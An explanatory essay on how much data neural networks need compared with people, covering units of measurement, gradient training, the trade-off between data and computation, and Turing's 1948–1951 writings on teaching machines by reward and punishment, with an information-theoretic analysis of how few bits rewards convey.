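# How many examples neural networks need compared with people, and what Turing said about teaching by reward and punishment

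## What is sample efficiency, and what counts as a sample?

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The learner can be a person, an animal or a machine, but the term is used mostly in research on artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, which learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

By this measure, networks look much less efficient than people. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood, while a leading language model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least fifty thousand times as many. (A token is the unit of text that such a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.) The kind of teaching may matter as well as the amount.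 In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that rewards and punishments alone can convey little information to a pupil. But a ratio like fifty thousand means little unless we know what was counted, what level of skill the learner reached, and what the learner knew beforehand.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021), a survey of programs that learn video games and simulated movement, defines a method's sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a given score on a given task. A method that needs half as many samples is therefore twice as efficient. One could instead fix the amount of data and compare the scores. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) treats less data for the same performance and better performance from the same data as two effects of one improvement. Dorner fixes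 the score because halving the data means the same thing in any game, while doubling the score has no clear meaning. The first thousand points in a game may be easy and the next thousand nearly impossible.

The formula depends on the task and the level of performance, so a learner has no single sample efficiency. In an invented example, two learners must name the birds in photographs. Learner A has already seen a million other photographs without labels, and studies each new labelled photograph once. Learner B has no earlier training and goes through its labelled photographs ten times.

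| What one counts | Learner A | Learner B | Who needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs, up to 70% right | 50 | 200 | A |
| Labelled photographs, up to 90% right | 2,000 | 1,000 | B |
| Viewings of labelled photographs, up to 90% right | 2,000 | 10,000 | A |
| All photographs ever seen, up to 90% right | 1,002,000 | 1,000 | B |

Every change in the measure reverses the ranking, and no single row is right for every purpose. Someone who pays an ornithologist for each label will care about the first two rows. Someone who wants to know which learning method is better in itself has to look at the last row, because A's quick start came from its prior, which is what a learner already knows or assumes before it sees the data for a task. Most disputes about people and networks are about which of these measures to use.

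### Tokens, frames, pictures and attempts

For language, researchers count words or tokens, and the choice of unit can decide which model looks more efficient. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, trained some models on program code cut into tokens and others on the same kind of code as raw bytes, the units in which a computer stores single characters. After 100 billion symbols each, the largest token model solved 29.3% of the problems in a programming test and the largest byte model 24.4%. But a token in their data covered 3.7 bytes on average, so the token model had trained on 3.7 times as much code. When both kinds of model get the same amount of code, the byte models usually do better, since they use more computation on each stretch of it, though Zheng and colleagues add that this does not hold for every size of model and length of training. Tokens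 also differ in how useful they are for training. A model would learn little grammar from a million tokens of telephone directory, for example. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two collections of equal length can differ in variety, repetition, quality and relevance to the task.

For video games, the usual units are frames (the still images that make up the video) or hours of play. DQN, a program that learned dozens of Atari games in 2015, used 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. By 2020, the largest number of frames used by a project in Dorner's survey was 90 billion, or nearly 48 years of play. These figures measure time inside the game. Training can take much less real time, because many copies of a game can run at once and faster than a person could follow. A later program called MuZero got through 20 billion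 frames in half a day. Such programs also often choose an action only at every fourth frame, so 100,000 decisions, 400,000 frames and a little under two hours of play can all describe the same amount of experience.

In research on object recognition, a sample is a picture that somebody has labelled with a name. In research on learning by reward, a sample is often an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to the reward. An episode might be a game of chess or a written solution to a mathematics problem, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

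There is no standard conversion between these units. A video frame takes up much more data than a word, but most of that data repeats the previous frame. An hour-long driving lesson includes moving images, the feel of the pedals and perhaps a few hundred spoken words, and there is no agreed way to count all this in tokens. Comparisons are safest within one unit. Comparisons across units depend on an assumed conversion, which often determines the result.

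### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training changes. A large language model has many billions of them. The parameters start out random, so the first results are nonsense. Training then repeats the same short routine an enormous number of times.

First the network makes a prediction. A language model that has read "the cat sat on the" gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next; suppose it gives "mat" a quarter. Then the training program compares the prediction with what the text actually says. If the next word is indeed "mat", the error is the surprise of seeing something to which the model had given only a quarter, and one can measure surprise in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. An event with a probability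 of one quarter is worth two such answers, or 2 bits. In general the surprise is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what came. Finally the program works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher value would have made the error larger or smaller, and how steeply, and it moves them all a little way in the better direction:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope of the error

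After this, the model may give "mat" a probability of 26%, which lowers the surprise to 1.94 bits. The steps have to be small because a change big enough to get this sentence exactly right would damage the network's predictions for many others.

### Right answers, running text and scores

The routine needs an error to work on, and what the learner sees determines how much it can learn from that error. Suppose a network has to multiply 17 by 24.

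The most direct way to teach a network is to show it the right answer. The network produces an answer, the training program compares it with the right one, 408, and the correction moves the network's answer toward 408. Training on labelled pictures works the same way, but in both cases somebody has to supply every answer.

A text, on the other hand, contains its own answers. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give an example in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* If the text is A B C D, the model receives A B C and has to produce B C D, predicting B from A, C from A B, and D from A B C. A page of a thousand tokens thus provides 999 exercises with answers, and nobody has to label anything. Most of these exercises have nothing to do with multiplication, but a page that works through 17 × 24 gives the model the correct result of every intermediate step as well as the final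 answer. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, consists of this exercise over a vast body of text.

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. Here the network writes out its own attempt, arrives at 398 and gets a zero. The learner cannot tell from the zero that the answer was 408, or that the slip came in the second line. It can only try something else, and if every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and it has no reason to prefer one attempt to another. How much the learner can learn from a verdict of right or wrong therefore depends on the pass rate, the probability that its attempt at a given task succeeds. At a pass rate of one half, the verdict gives exactly one bit of information. When success is very rare or nearly certain, the verdict gives less on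 average, because it is usually what one would have guessed. These amounts are the same whether the episode is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

Scores still have advantages. They apply to the learner's own attempts, including its mistakes, and a teacher can give them without being able to produce a right answer. For example, it is much easier to see that a robot has fallen over than to write down the motor commands that would have kept it upright.

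### Saving data and saving computation

Compute efficiency is how little calculation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. It often trades off against sample efficiency, because one way to need less data is to do more calculation on the data available.

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured this exchange on simulated movement tasks. Their programs store past experience and learn from it to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the experimenter can choose how many updates to the parameters the program makes for each new sample. With more updates per sample, the programs reached the same performance on fewer samples and more computation. The samples needed followed the curve

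samples needed ≈ minimum + (β / σ)^α

where σ is the number of updates per sample and α and β are constants that depend on the task and the target. As σ grows the second term shrinks towards nothing, but the minimum stays, so on this curve no amount of extra work brings the data below it. Rybkin and colleagues add the two resources into one budget, computation plus a price times data, and the best σ depends on that price. There are other ways to get more out of a sample. The simplest reinforcement learning methods use each one once and throw it away, while others, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, use their samples to build a model of how the environment behaves and then practise inside the model. That saves samples only if the model's predictions are good.

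One way to need less text is to train a model on the same text more than once. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), research from 2023 found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, after which the gains fade quickly. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) quantify this decline in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They count D fresh tokens and D′ repeated or paraphrased ones as worth D + η × D′ fresh tokens, where η is between 0 (useless) and 1 (as good as fresh). In their experiments, η fell as repetition increased, so the total value in fresh tokens levelled off, and did so sooner for larger models. They tested only small models, with at most 600 million parameters, so their conclusions about large ones are extrapolated.

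Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well networks could learn from 200 million tokens of text with no limit on computation. They trained networks on the text repeatedly, with a penalty on large parameter values up to about thirty times stronger than usual, which discourages memorising the text. They also averaged the predictions of several networks. By their estimate, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to do equally well. That estimate assumes infinitely many networks of infinite size, so the gain from any real training run would be smaller.

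Extra computation can change which of two methods looks better on the same data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary next-token models with diffusion models, which learn by filling in blanks at random places in a text. Both trained on the same 100 million tokens. After one pass through the data, the ordinary model's average error was 7.07 and the diffusion model's was 10.65 (in natural-log units, not bits; lower is better). Blind guessing among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would score about 10.8, so the diffusion model had learned almost nothing. But the ordinary models did best at around 50 passes, with an error of 3.71, and then got worse, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes and reached 3.55. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports the same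 reversal in models with a billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that diffusion models are more sample-efficient than ordinary ones. They trained models on 3 billion tokens for 120 passes. For some of the ordinary models, they switched off random parts of the network at each step, which is another guard against memorising. The best of these averaged 51.3% on six language tests, compared with 48.1% for a diffusion model and 46.8% for an ordinary model without the guard. Much of the difference that had seemed to come from the type of model came from the training recipe, so a fair figure for sample efficiency has to be reported with the whole training procedure.

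Sample efficiency is also different from cost. Dorner mentions a system that produced a billion frames of a simulated world for $25, a price at which it hardly matters how many a learner uses. The number matters much more for a robot that breaks when it falls. Training time and cost can also fall at different rates. In a public contest to reach a fixed accuracy on a standard collection of labelled pictures, one entry cut training time from ten days to 18 minutes, about 800-fold, but cut the cost only about ninefold. A developer may also find very inefficient learning affordable. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that a model can use what it learns once in billions of sessions, whereas a person who had to read every public computer program before writing one would reach retirement age before finishing.

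## What did Turing say about teaching a machine by reward and punishment?

Before Turing wrote that reward and punishment can convey only a little information, he had tried to teach a machine with them. He described the attempt in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, which employed him to design a computer. Most of the report is about how a machine might come to show intelligence, and it starts from the premise that human intelligence amounts to little without a suitable education.

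### The unorganised machine

Turing called a machine "unorganised" if it was put together "in a comparatively unsystematic way from some kind of standard components". Such a machine does nothing useful until training organises it. Turing thought that an infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, was an unorganised machine.

Two of Turing's designs were early neural networks. Each unit had two inputs, wired at random to the outputs of other units. At every clock tick, it produced a 0 if both inputs had been 1, and a 1 otherwise. In the second design, a trainer could switch each connection on or off. But *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996) points out that Turing had no procedure for deciding which connections to switch.

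Turing did have a procedure for a third design, the P-type machine, which is not a network. It has a table of numbered states, and each row gives an action to perform and a way of finding the next state. Most of the table is incomplete at the start. Turing reasoned that a child's training depends largely on "a system of rewards and punishments", so two inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain, should be enough to complete the table.

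Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified version of his example, with five states and two possible actions, A and B:

| State | Control digit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | A |
| 2 | 0, permanent | B |
| 3 | 1, tentative | B |
| 4 | blank | A |
| 5 | 1, permanent | B |

The machine finds its next state by doubling the number of its current state, adding the control digit, and taking the remainder after dividing by five. State 2 has the digit 0, so it leads to state 4.

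Suppose the machine starts in state 2. It performs B, moves to state 4, performs A, and finds no digit in the row for state 4. It picks one at random, say 0, and enters it tentatively. Twice 4 plus 0 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so the machine goes to state 3 and performs B. The tentative digit in that row is 1, and twice 3 plus 1 is 7, which leaves 2 when divided by 5, so the machine returns to state 2. If nobody interferes, it will repeat B, A, B for ever.

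The teacher can interfere at any moment with a pleasure or pain signal. A pleasure signal makes every tentative entry permanent, which fixes the loop. A pain signal erases every tentative entry, so the machine has to pick again the next time it reaches state 4. If it picks 1, the remainder is 4, and the machine stays in state 4 and keeps performing A until another pain signal arrives.

Turing intended pain for behaviour that was wrong and pleasure only for behaviour that was "particularly right". This caution with pleasure makes sense, because under these rules nothing can undo a reward given too early. Both signals also act on the whole table, so a teacher who approves of the digit in state 4 but not the one in state 3 can convey this only by timing the signal carefully.

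### What the machine learned

Turing wanted to turn a P-type machine into a universal machine, which can carry out any computation given the right instructions. He thought this was probably possible with the existing design, but "not easy". He succeeded after giving the machine a tape to write on as external memory. He did this by hand, using what he called a paper machine, which is a person with pencil, paper and a rubber who follows the rules exactly. At the time, the only electronic computer that could store its own program was a small prototype in Manchester.

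Turing found the method "perhaps a little disappointing" and too unlike the way one would really teach a child. Copeland and Proudfoot say it took considerable intelligence from the trainer, and they conclude that the experiments did not succeed as a search for ways of teaching. Proudfoot's *Child machines* adds that part of the method was to let the machine run under continuous pain, and quotes Turing's remark that the machine "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching". Turing also began to try methods closer to an ordinary education, but gave up because the work was "altogether too laborious".

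Copeland and Proudfoot think Turing lacked an idea that later training methods depended on, that of giving every connection in a network an adjustable strength and changing it a little at a time. Small changes let a network move smoothly towards the right behaviour, but Turing's trainer could only switch a connection fully on or off. Their comment is about his networks, but it also applies to the P-type machine, because its control digits are either 0 or 1 and one pain signal can erase a nearly correct set of them.

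Half a century later, Ovi Chris Rouly built working versions of the machine. *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* describes an experiment in which a simulated mouse had to find food in an enclosure by its smell. Any reduction in the mouse's hunger counted as pleasure. Rouly ran 255 mice that could smell but not learn, and none survived. Of 255 mice with a P-type machine, most also failed to learn how to survive and several were marginally successful, but three learned to stay beside the food and did so well that Rouly had to stop them. The experiment shows that the procedure can work, but three out of 255 is a poor rate. These machines also had help that Turing's did not, since they chose their actions from a prepared library of suitable behaviour.

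### The child machine

Turing (1950) returned to the subject two years after the report, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Most of the paper is about the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. In the last section, "Learning Machines", Turing asks how to produce a machine that plays the game well.

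Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He thought this would be faster than writing the adult program by hand, which he guessed would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because then the child program would be easy to write. If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter would try another. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because a person who sees the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

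Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Measured in text, that estimate was far too low for today's language models, but Turing was thinking of a teacher's work, and no teacher goes through a model's training text with it.

Turing expected some practical difficulties in teaching a machine. It would have no legs, so it could not be sent to fill the coal scuttle, and at school the other children would make fun of it. He did not think missing legs or eyes mattered much, and he cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Her case showed, he wrote, that education is possible as long as there is "communication in both directions" by some means. The paper discusses rewards next, but they don't meet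 this condition, because a reward signal goes only from teacher to pupil and carries very little information.

Turing proposed building the machine so that a punishment signal makes whatever happened shortly before it unlikely to happen again, and a reward signal makes whatever led up to it more likely to happen again. He defined the signals by these effects and noted that the definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine.

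He then says he taught "one such child-machine" a few things, but by too unorthodox a method for this to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot take this machine to be the P-type machine of 1948, though Copeland, in a later introduction to a reprint of the 1950 paper, says only that it probably is. The identification fits well, since Turing complains about the teaching method in both 1948 and 1950.

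### The limit, and the boy who learned "Casabianca"

Turing had become less confident in rewards since 1948, when he wrote that two inputs ought to be enough. He now wrote that rewards and punishments "can at best be a part of the teaching process". If the teacher has "no other means of communicating to the pupil", the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

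Turing gives no proof, but one follows from a definition earlier in the paper, where he measures a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in. A signal that is either a reward or a punishment has two states, so its capacity is one bit. A series of N such signals can take 2^N forms, so its capacity is N bits. However clever the pupil is, it cannot work out from N signals which of more than 2^N possibilities the teacher has in mind.

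Turing needed the words "roughly speaking" at the start of his sentence, because a teacher who can also do nothing has three choices at each step, so silence may inform the pupil as well. A choice among three options can convey at most about 1.6 bits, which is also the capacity of one of the paper's examples, a wheel that clicks round through three positions. Stronger and weaker punishments would raise the figure, but not by much. A teacher with sixteen grades of reward conveys at most 4 bits with each.

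Turing's example is a child learning "Casabianca", a poem by Felicia Hemans that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. The child can discover the text only by guessing, as in the game of Twenty Questions, rather than by hearing or reading it. The teacher answers each guess yes or no, and every "no" is a blow. By the end the child would feel "very sore indeed". The number of blows, which the next section works out, depends on how well the child guesses.

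The blows may be an excellent way to make a child try hard, or recite a poem the child already knows, but they cannot supply the words. Turing is describing a limit on how much information rewards and punishments carry. He doesn't discuss here how strongly rewards motivate a pupil or whether punishing children is right.

The limit looks severe next to Turing's estimate of a billion binary digits, although he did not make this comparison. A teacher would need at least ten million rewards and punishments to supply even one per cent of that amount by those means alone.

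### Orders in a symbolic language

Turing concludes that the teacher needs other, "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would still use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, for instance a symbolic one, but would send the orders through these channels. Turing says this will greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments required.

An invented example shows why. A machine can perform sixteen actions, and its teacher has a command word for each. At first the words mean nothing to the machine. It hears one, tries an action, and receives a reward or a punishment, until it has matched every word with its action. This stage is as slow as any other teaching by reward. But afterwards the teacher can send a ten-word order, which specifies one of 16^10, or about a trillion, possible sequences of actions. The order carries 40 bits of information,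 and the machine receives it without any reward. Using only rewards and punishments, the teacher would need at least 40 signals to convey an arbitrary sequence of that length, and would have to start again for the next one.

Rewards teach the pupil to follow instructions in the language, and most of what it learns after that is taught through the language. The weak point of the proposal is that Turing does not say how many rewards the first stage would take. If the language is rich, learning to follow it might be most of the education.

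One way round the difficulty is to build more into the machine from the start. Turing says opinions may differ on how complex a child machine should be. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in, so that it would not have to learn logic. The second machine would have a stronger prior. Its store would consist largely of definitions and propositions, each with a status, such as well-established fact, conjecture, proved theorem or statement by an authority. Turing calls some of these propositions imperatives, and the machine would automatically carry out an imperative as soon as it counted as well established.

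In Turing's example, a teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine records as a fact that the teacher has said so. Its store also contains the proposition "Everything that teacher says is true". From these it infers the imperative "Do your homework now", which becomes well established, and the machine begins its homework. Nobody rewards or punishes it during this exchange. Turing does not explain how the proposition about the teacher would get into the store, but once it is there, the machine can apply it to every later order.

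Turing thought that a machine without limbs could obey only rather intellectual orders, and that the most important would be about how to reason. At any point in a proof, the rules of logic permit many steps, all of them valid, and a brilliant reasoner chooses among them better than a "footling" one. One order that would help is never to use a method when a faster one is known. The teacher could supply some of these orders, and the machine could work out others from its own experience.

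In the last pages of the paper, Turing returns to trial and error. He describes learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and recommends including a random element, as the P-type machine had. His example is finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (the answer is 81). One can try the numbers in order or pick them at random. Random search may try the same number twice, but it needs no record of what it has tried, and it doesn't have to work through a long stretch without solutions first. Since many different kinds of behaviour would probably satisfy a teacher, Turing thought random search was the better method for learning.

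### The schoolmaster in the 1951 talk

In his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), Turing argued against the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He again planned to start with a fairly simple machine and expose it to a suitable range of experience. He thought education would in practice be essential for producing a reasonably intelligent machine within a reasonably short time.

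Turing wanted a "highly competent schoolmaster" to teach the machine, someone who was interested in the project but had no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. That rules out the kind of help he had given his own P-type machine. A teacher who cannot look at the machine's table has to teach through the inputs, as one does with a child.

In the talk, Turing also suggests how the teacher could punish less. The machine would come to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they had regularly accompanied pleasure or pain. It might learn that certain expressions of anger on the schoolmaster's face were so ominous that he no longer had to "apply the cane". This does not by itself get round the limit Turing described in 1950, because if an angry look merely replaces the cane, the pupil still learns only that something was wrong.

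### What counts as an unemotional channel?

Turing put the word "unemotional" in quotation marks and did not define it. Proudfoot connects it with the design of the P-type machine, which could have inputs other than pleasure and pain, which Turing called "sense stimuli". On this reading, a channel is unemotional if it does not work by reward or punishment, whatever the tone of the message. The content of a furious order in plain words would still travel through an unemotional channel.

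Turing also used "emotional" in another sense, which Proudfoot discusses at more length. In 1948 he called intelligence an "emotional concept", because whether we regard something as intelligent depends on our own state of mind and training as well as on how it behaves. Here the word describes the people judging the machine. Neither use of the word ascribes emotions to the machine.

Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation*, read the passage more broadly. They first compare Turing's rule for rewards with Q-learning, a method from 1989 in which a program estimates from experience how likely each action is to lead to eventual success. In its simple form, Q-learning builds no model of what will happen next. A learner that did build one could learn from everything it observed, including patterns with no direct link to success or failure. Freer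 and colleagues take the unemotional channels to correspond to these patterns. Knowledge of this kind stays useful when the goal changes. A rat that has learned the layout of a maze, rather than only which turns lead to the cheese, does not have to start again when someone moves the cheese.

This reading goes further than Turing's own words. His channels run from a teacher to a pupil, and he uses them only to send orders. But other parts of the 1950 paper fit the broader reading. Near the end, Turing considers giving a machine the "best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them, which is neither an order nor a reward. He also lists "other experience, not to be described as education" as part of what makes an adult mind, along with the mind's initial state and its education.

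## How much can a learner find out from rewards alone?

Turing's figure of one bit per signal is a maximum, and most rewards convey much less. The amount depends on the pass rate, p.

### An answer compared with a verdict

Suppose a question has one right answer, and the learner gives it with probability p. A teacher who shows the learner that answer conveys −log₂(p) bits of information. Language model training uses the same measure of surprise for the next token.

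A teacher who only marks the learner's attempt can give two verdicts. "Right" comes with probability p and carries −log₂(p) bits. "Wrong" comes with probability 1 − p and carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each verdict by how often it comes gives the average, known as the entropy of the verdict:

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a right-or-wrong verdict |
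|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 8 | 3.0 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

In the top row, each "wrong" rules out only one possibility in 100,000. A learner that nearly always succeeds also gets little from each reward, but it has little left to learn. The beginner gets the least from each reward even though it has the most to learn. Even a tenfold improvement, to a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, raises the average information per reward to only 0.0015 bits.

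Seeing the right answer gives a learner at least as much information, on average, as a verdict does, because a learner that has the right answer can mark its own attempt. The bottom row of the table seems to show the opposite because it compares a single case with an average. The figure of 0.15 bits for seeing the answer applies only when the learner's favourite answer turns out to be right. One time in ten the favourite is wrong, and seeing the right answer then gives at least 3.3 bits. The average over both cases is at least 0.47 bits.

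A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, reports a small experiment on this difference. A simple network had to memorise one number out of N. When it was shown the number, it needed two episodes, whatever N was. With only right-or-wrong feedback, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. Random guessing would take N attempts on average, so the network did worse than chance in all three cases.

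Evidence from harder tasks also suggests that verdicts are most useful near a pass rate of one half. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on software engineering, with eight attempts at each task. If a model failed nearly all eight, they restarted it partway through one of its successes, and if it passed nearly all, they restarted it partway through one of its failures. Both changes moved the pass rate towards one half. A model with 14 billion parameters matched the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and one with 32 billion came close to it in 173 hours instead of 268. Part of the time saved came from reusing the beginnings of earlier attempts, but the number of training steps also fell, by factors of 1.76 and 1.41. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the training runs to see how much of the gain was luck, though two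 smaller models also learned faster on mathematics problems.

### "Casabianca" in numbers

Hemans, in *Casabianca*, takes 241 words to tell how a boy stays on a burning ship because his dying father cannot give him leave to go. To keep the arithmetic simple, call it 250 words, and suppose the child knows that each comes from a list of 5,000. The text then amounts to 250 × log₂(5,000), or about 3,070 bits. By Turing's limit, a child who gets only yes-or-no answers cannot be sure of finding the text with fewer answers than that. The number the child really needs depends on the questions:

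| Method | What it takes | Blows, at one per "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that halve the remaining words | 3,250 answers | about 1,600 |
| Guessing one word at a time | about 625,000 guesses | nearly 625,000 |
| Guessing the whole poem at once | a search through about 10^925 possible texts | beyond counting |
| Dictation | one reading | none |

A halving question might be "Does the word come before 'lantern' in the dictionary?" Thirteen such questions can identify any word on the list, since 2^13 is 8,192. A child who can only ask "Is it 'lantern'?" needs about 2,500 guesses per word on average. At ten seconds a question, learning all 250 words takes nine hours by halving and about 1,700 hours by guessing each word. If the teacher will judge only complete recitals, the child must search among 5,000^250 possible texts, too many for any child or computer to try.

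All these methods stay within Turing's limit of one bit per answer, but they differ in what the child may ask. A halving question splits the possibilities evenly and gives nearly one bit, while a guess at one word out of 5,000 gives only about 0.003 bits on average. The kind of question allowed therefore matters as much as the limit.

In reinforcement learning, the learner can usually only make an attempt and find out whether it succeeded. To ask questions that each rule out half the remaining possibilities, the child needs a language that the teacher understands. Turing's comparison with Twenty Questions therefore already assumes that the pupil has an unemotional channel to the teacher. Without that channel, the child would be punished much more often.

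Prior knowledge helps a learner who guesses word by word more than one who uses the halving method. Suppose grammar, metre and rhyme leave 32 equally plausible words at each place in the poem. The halving method then needs five questions a word, or 1,250 in all, a reduction of a little over 60%. Guessing word by word needs about 4,100 guesses instead of 625,000, a reduction of more than 99%.

### How firm is the limit?

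Grading the rewards adds only a few bits to each, but it can speed up learning far more than that number suggests. Suppose the teacher marks each complete recital by the number of words in the right place. A score from 0 to 250 carries at most 8 bits, but it shows partial success, so the child can change one word at a time and keep each change that raises the score. The child can then find the poem in about 625,000 recitals instead of searching through 10^925 texts.

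However, more bits do not always help. In one version of the blog experiment, the reward depended on how close the network's number was to the target. A person could work out the target from a few such rewards. The network took 7,004 episodes when there were ten possible numbers, and with a hundred it had still not succeeded after 10,000. According to the post, the network settled on answers that earned only part of the reward. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) mentions a theory of information that starts from this kind of gap between the information a learner receives and the information it can use.

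The formula gives an average, but a success provides far more information than a failure. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, a failure provides 0.000014 bits and a success provides 16.6. A success is as informative as being shown the answer, because the learner's own attempt is then the answer. Over 90% of the average information comes from these rare successes, so a learner loses little by saving only the successes and studying them repeatedly. It still has to make 100,000 random attempts, on average, to get one.

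Many rewards convey less information than H(p), because that formula applies only if the teacher marks correctly. If the teacher decides each verdict by tossing a coin, the verdict has an entropy of one bit, but the pupil learns nothing about the task. A teacher who marks one attempt in ten wrongly can convey at most 0.53 bits per verdict. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies this point to people who compare two options and pick the better one. If they look only briefly, their choices can have high entropy but carry almost no information about what they would prefer after careful thought.

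"Casabianca" is also unusually hard to learn by reward, because only one text is right. Most skills can be performed acceptably in many ways, as Turing assumed when he recommended random search. If one in a hundred random attempts would satisfy the teacher, a learner needs about a hundred attempts, however many possible behaviors there are. Finding an acceptable attempt then takes only log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information.

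Tolerating errors saves much less when there is still only one right answer. According to a theorem in *InfoPO* (2026), an agent that has to work out which of M equally likely things a user wants, with a probability e of getting it wrong, must gather at least

log₂(M) − H(e) − e × log₂(M − 1) bits.

For 1,024 possibilities, certainty takes 10 bits. An agent that may be wrong one time in ten still needs 8.5.

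Turing's limit also covers only the information a pupil gets from rewards, and most learners observe other things while they act. In a game of chess, the opponent might make 40 moves. If each were an unpredictable choice among 30, the moves would carry almost 200 bits, while a result of win or loss carries at most one. Real moves are more predictable, but they still carry far more information than the result. A bare policy gradient only makes actions from better-than-average episodes more likely and actions from worse ones less likely, so it wastes most of this information. The learner uses the opponent's moves to choose its own, but it isn't trained to predict them. A learner with a world model is also trained to predict what it observes, including those moves.

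### Which action deserves the credit?

All these figures are for an ideal learner that draws every possible conclusion from each verdict. Real methods learn less, and two of the reasons are unrelated to the number of bits in the reward.

One difficulty in learning from rewards alone is credit assignment, which means working out which actions in an episode caused the result. An episode can contain thousands of actions and produce only a single score at the end. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that attempts with entirely different mistakes can receive the same score, so the learner cannot tell from the score where or why an attempt went wrong.

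An ideal learner could solve simple cases quickly. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the learner goes left or right at random at each one, and success depends only on the direction it takes at one particular step. There are 2,000 possible rules, one for each combination of step and direction, so identifying the true rule takes 11 bits of information. Each episode has a 50% chance of success and eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. After 18 episodes, the chance that any wrong rule still fits the results is below one in a hundred.

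A plain policy gradient is much slower. It adjusts the probability of every action in an episode according to how far the episode's reward was above or below average. A success therefore reinforces 999 irrelevant choices along with the one that mattered. The irrelevant adjustments tend to cancel out over many episodes, but each update has to be small to limit their effect in the meantime.

Such an update may change billions of parameters at once, but the one-bit limit still applies. The learner computes the direction of the changes from its own attempt, and the teacher's verdict determines only whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

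The other loss comes from noise. A policy gradient method uses a batch of episodes to estimate how to change the network, and when successes are rare, the estimate depends heavily on luck. With a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 and batches of 100 episodes, about nine batches in ten contain no successes. Most of the rest contain only one, and the update then pushes the network strongly towards whatever happened in that episode, useful or not. At a pass rate of one half, a batch of 100 would nearly always contain between 40 and 60 successes, so accidents in single episodes would matter much less.

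These two problems need different remedies. Larger batches reduce the noise, but they use more episodes and don't make it any clearer which actions in each one helped. Rewarding individual steps does make that clearer and also provides more bits per episode, but somebody has to judge the steps.

### Are all bits worth the same?

The number of bits in a signal measures how many possibilities it can distinguish, not how much it improves the learner. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the example of a developer who trains eight versions of a model and keeps the best. The choice conveys at most three bits, yet the best version may score far higher than the others.

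Bits can also be worthless. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from 1966 in which losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, so news of either carries the same information. The paper warns that a learner that tries to find out everything can get stuck in front of a television showing random noise, which always provides new information, none of it useful. A good learner looks for the relatively few bits it needs to act well.

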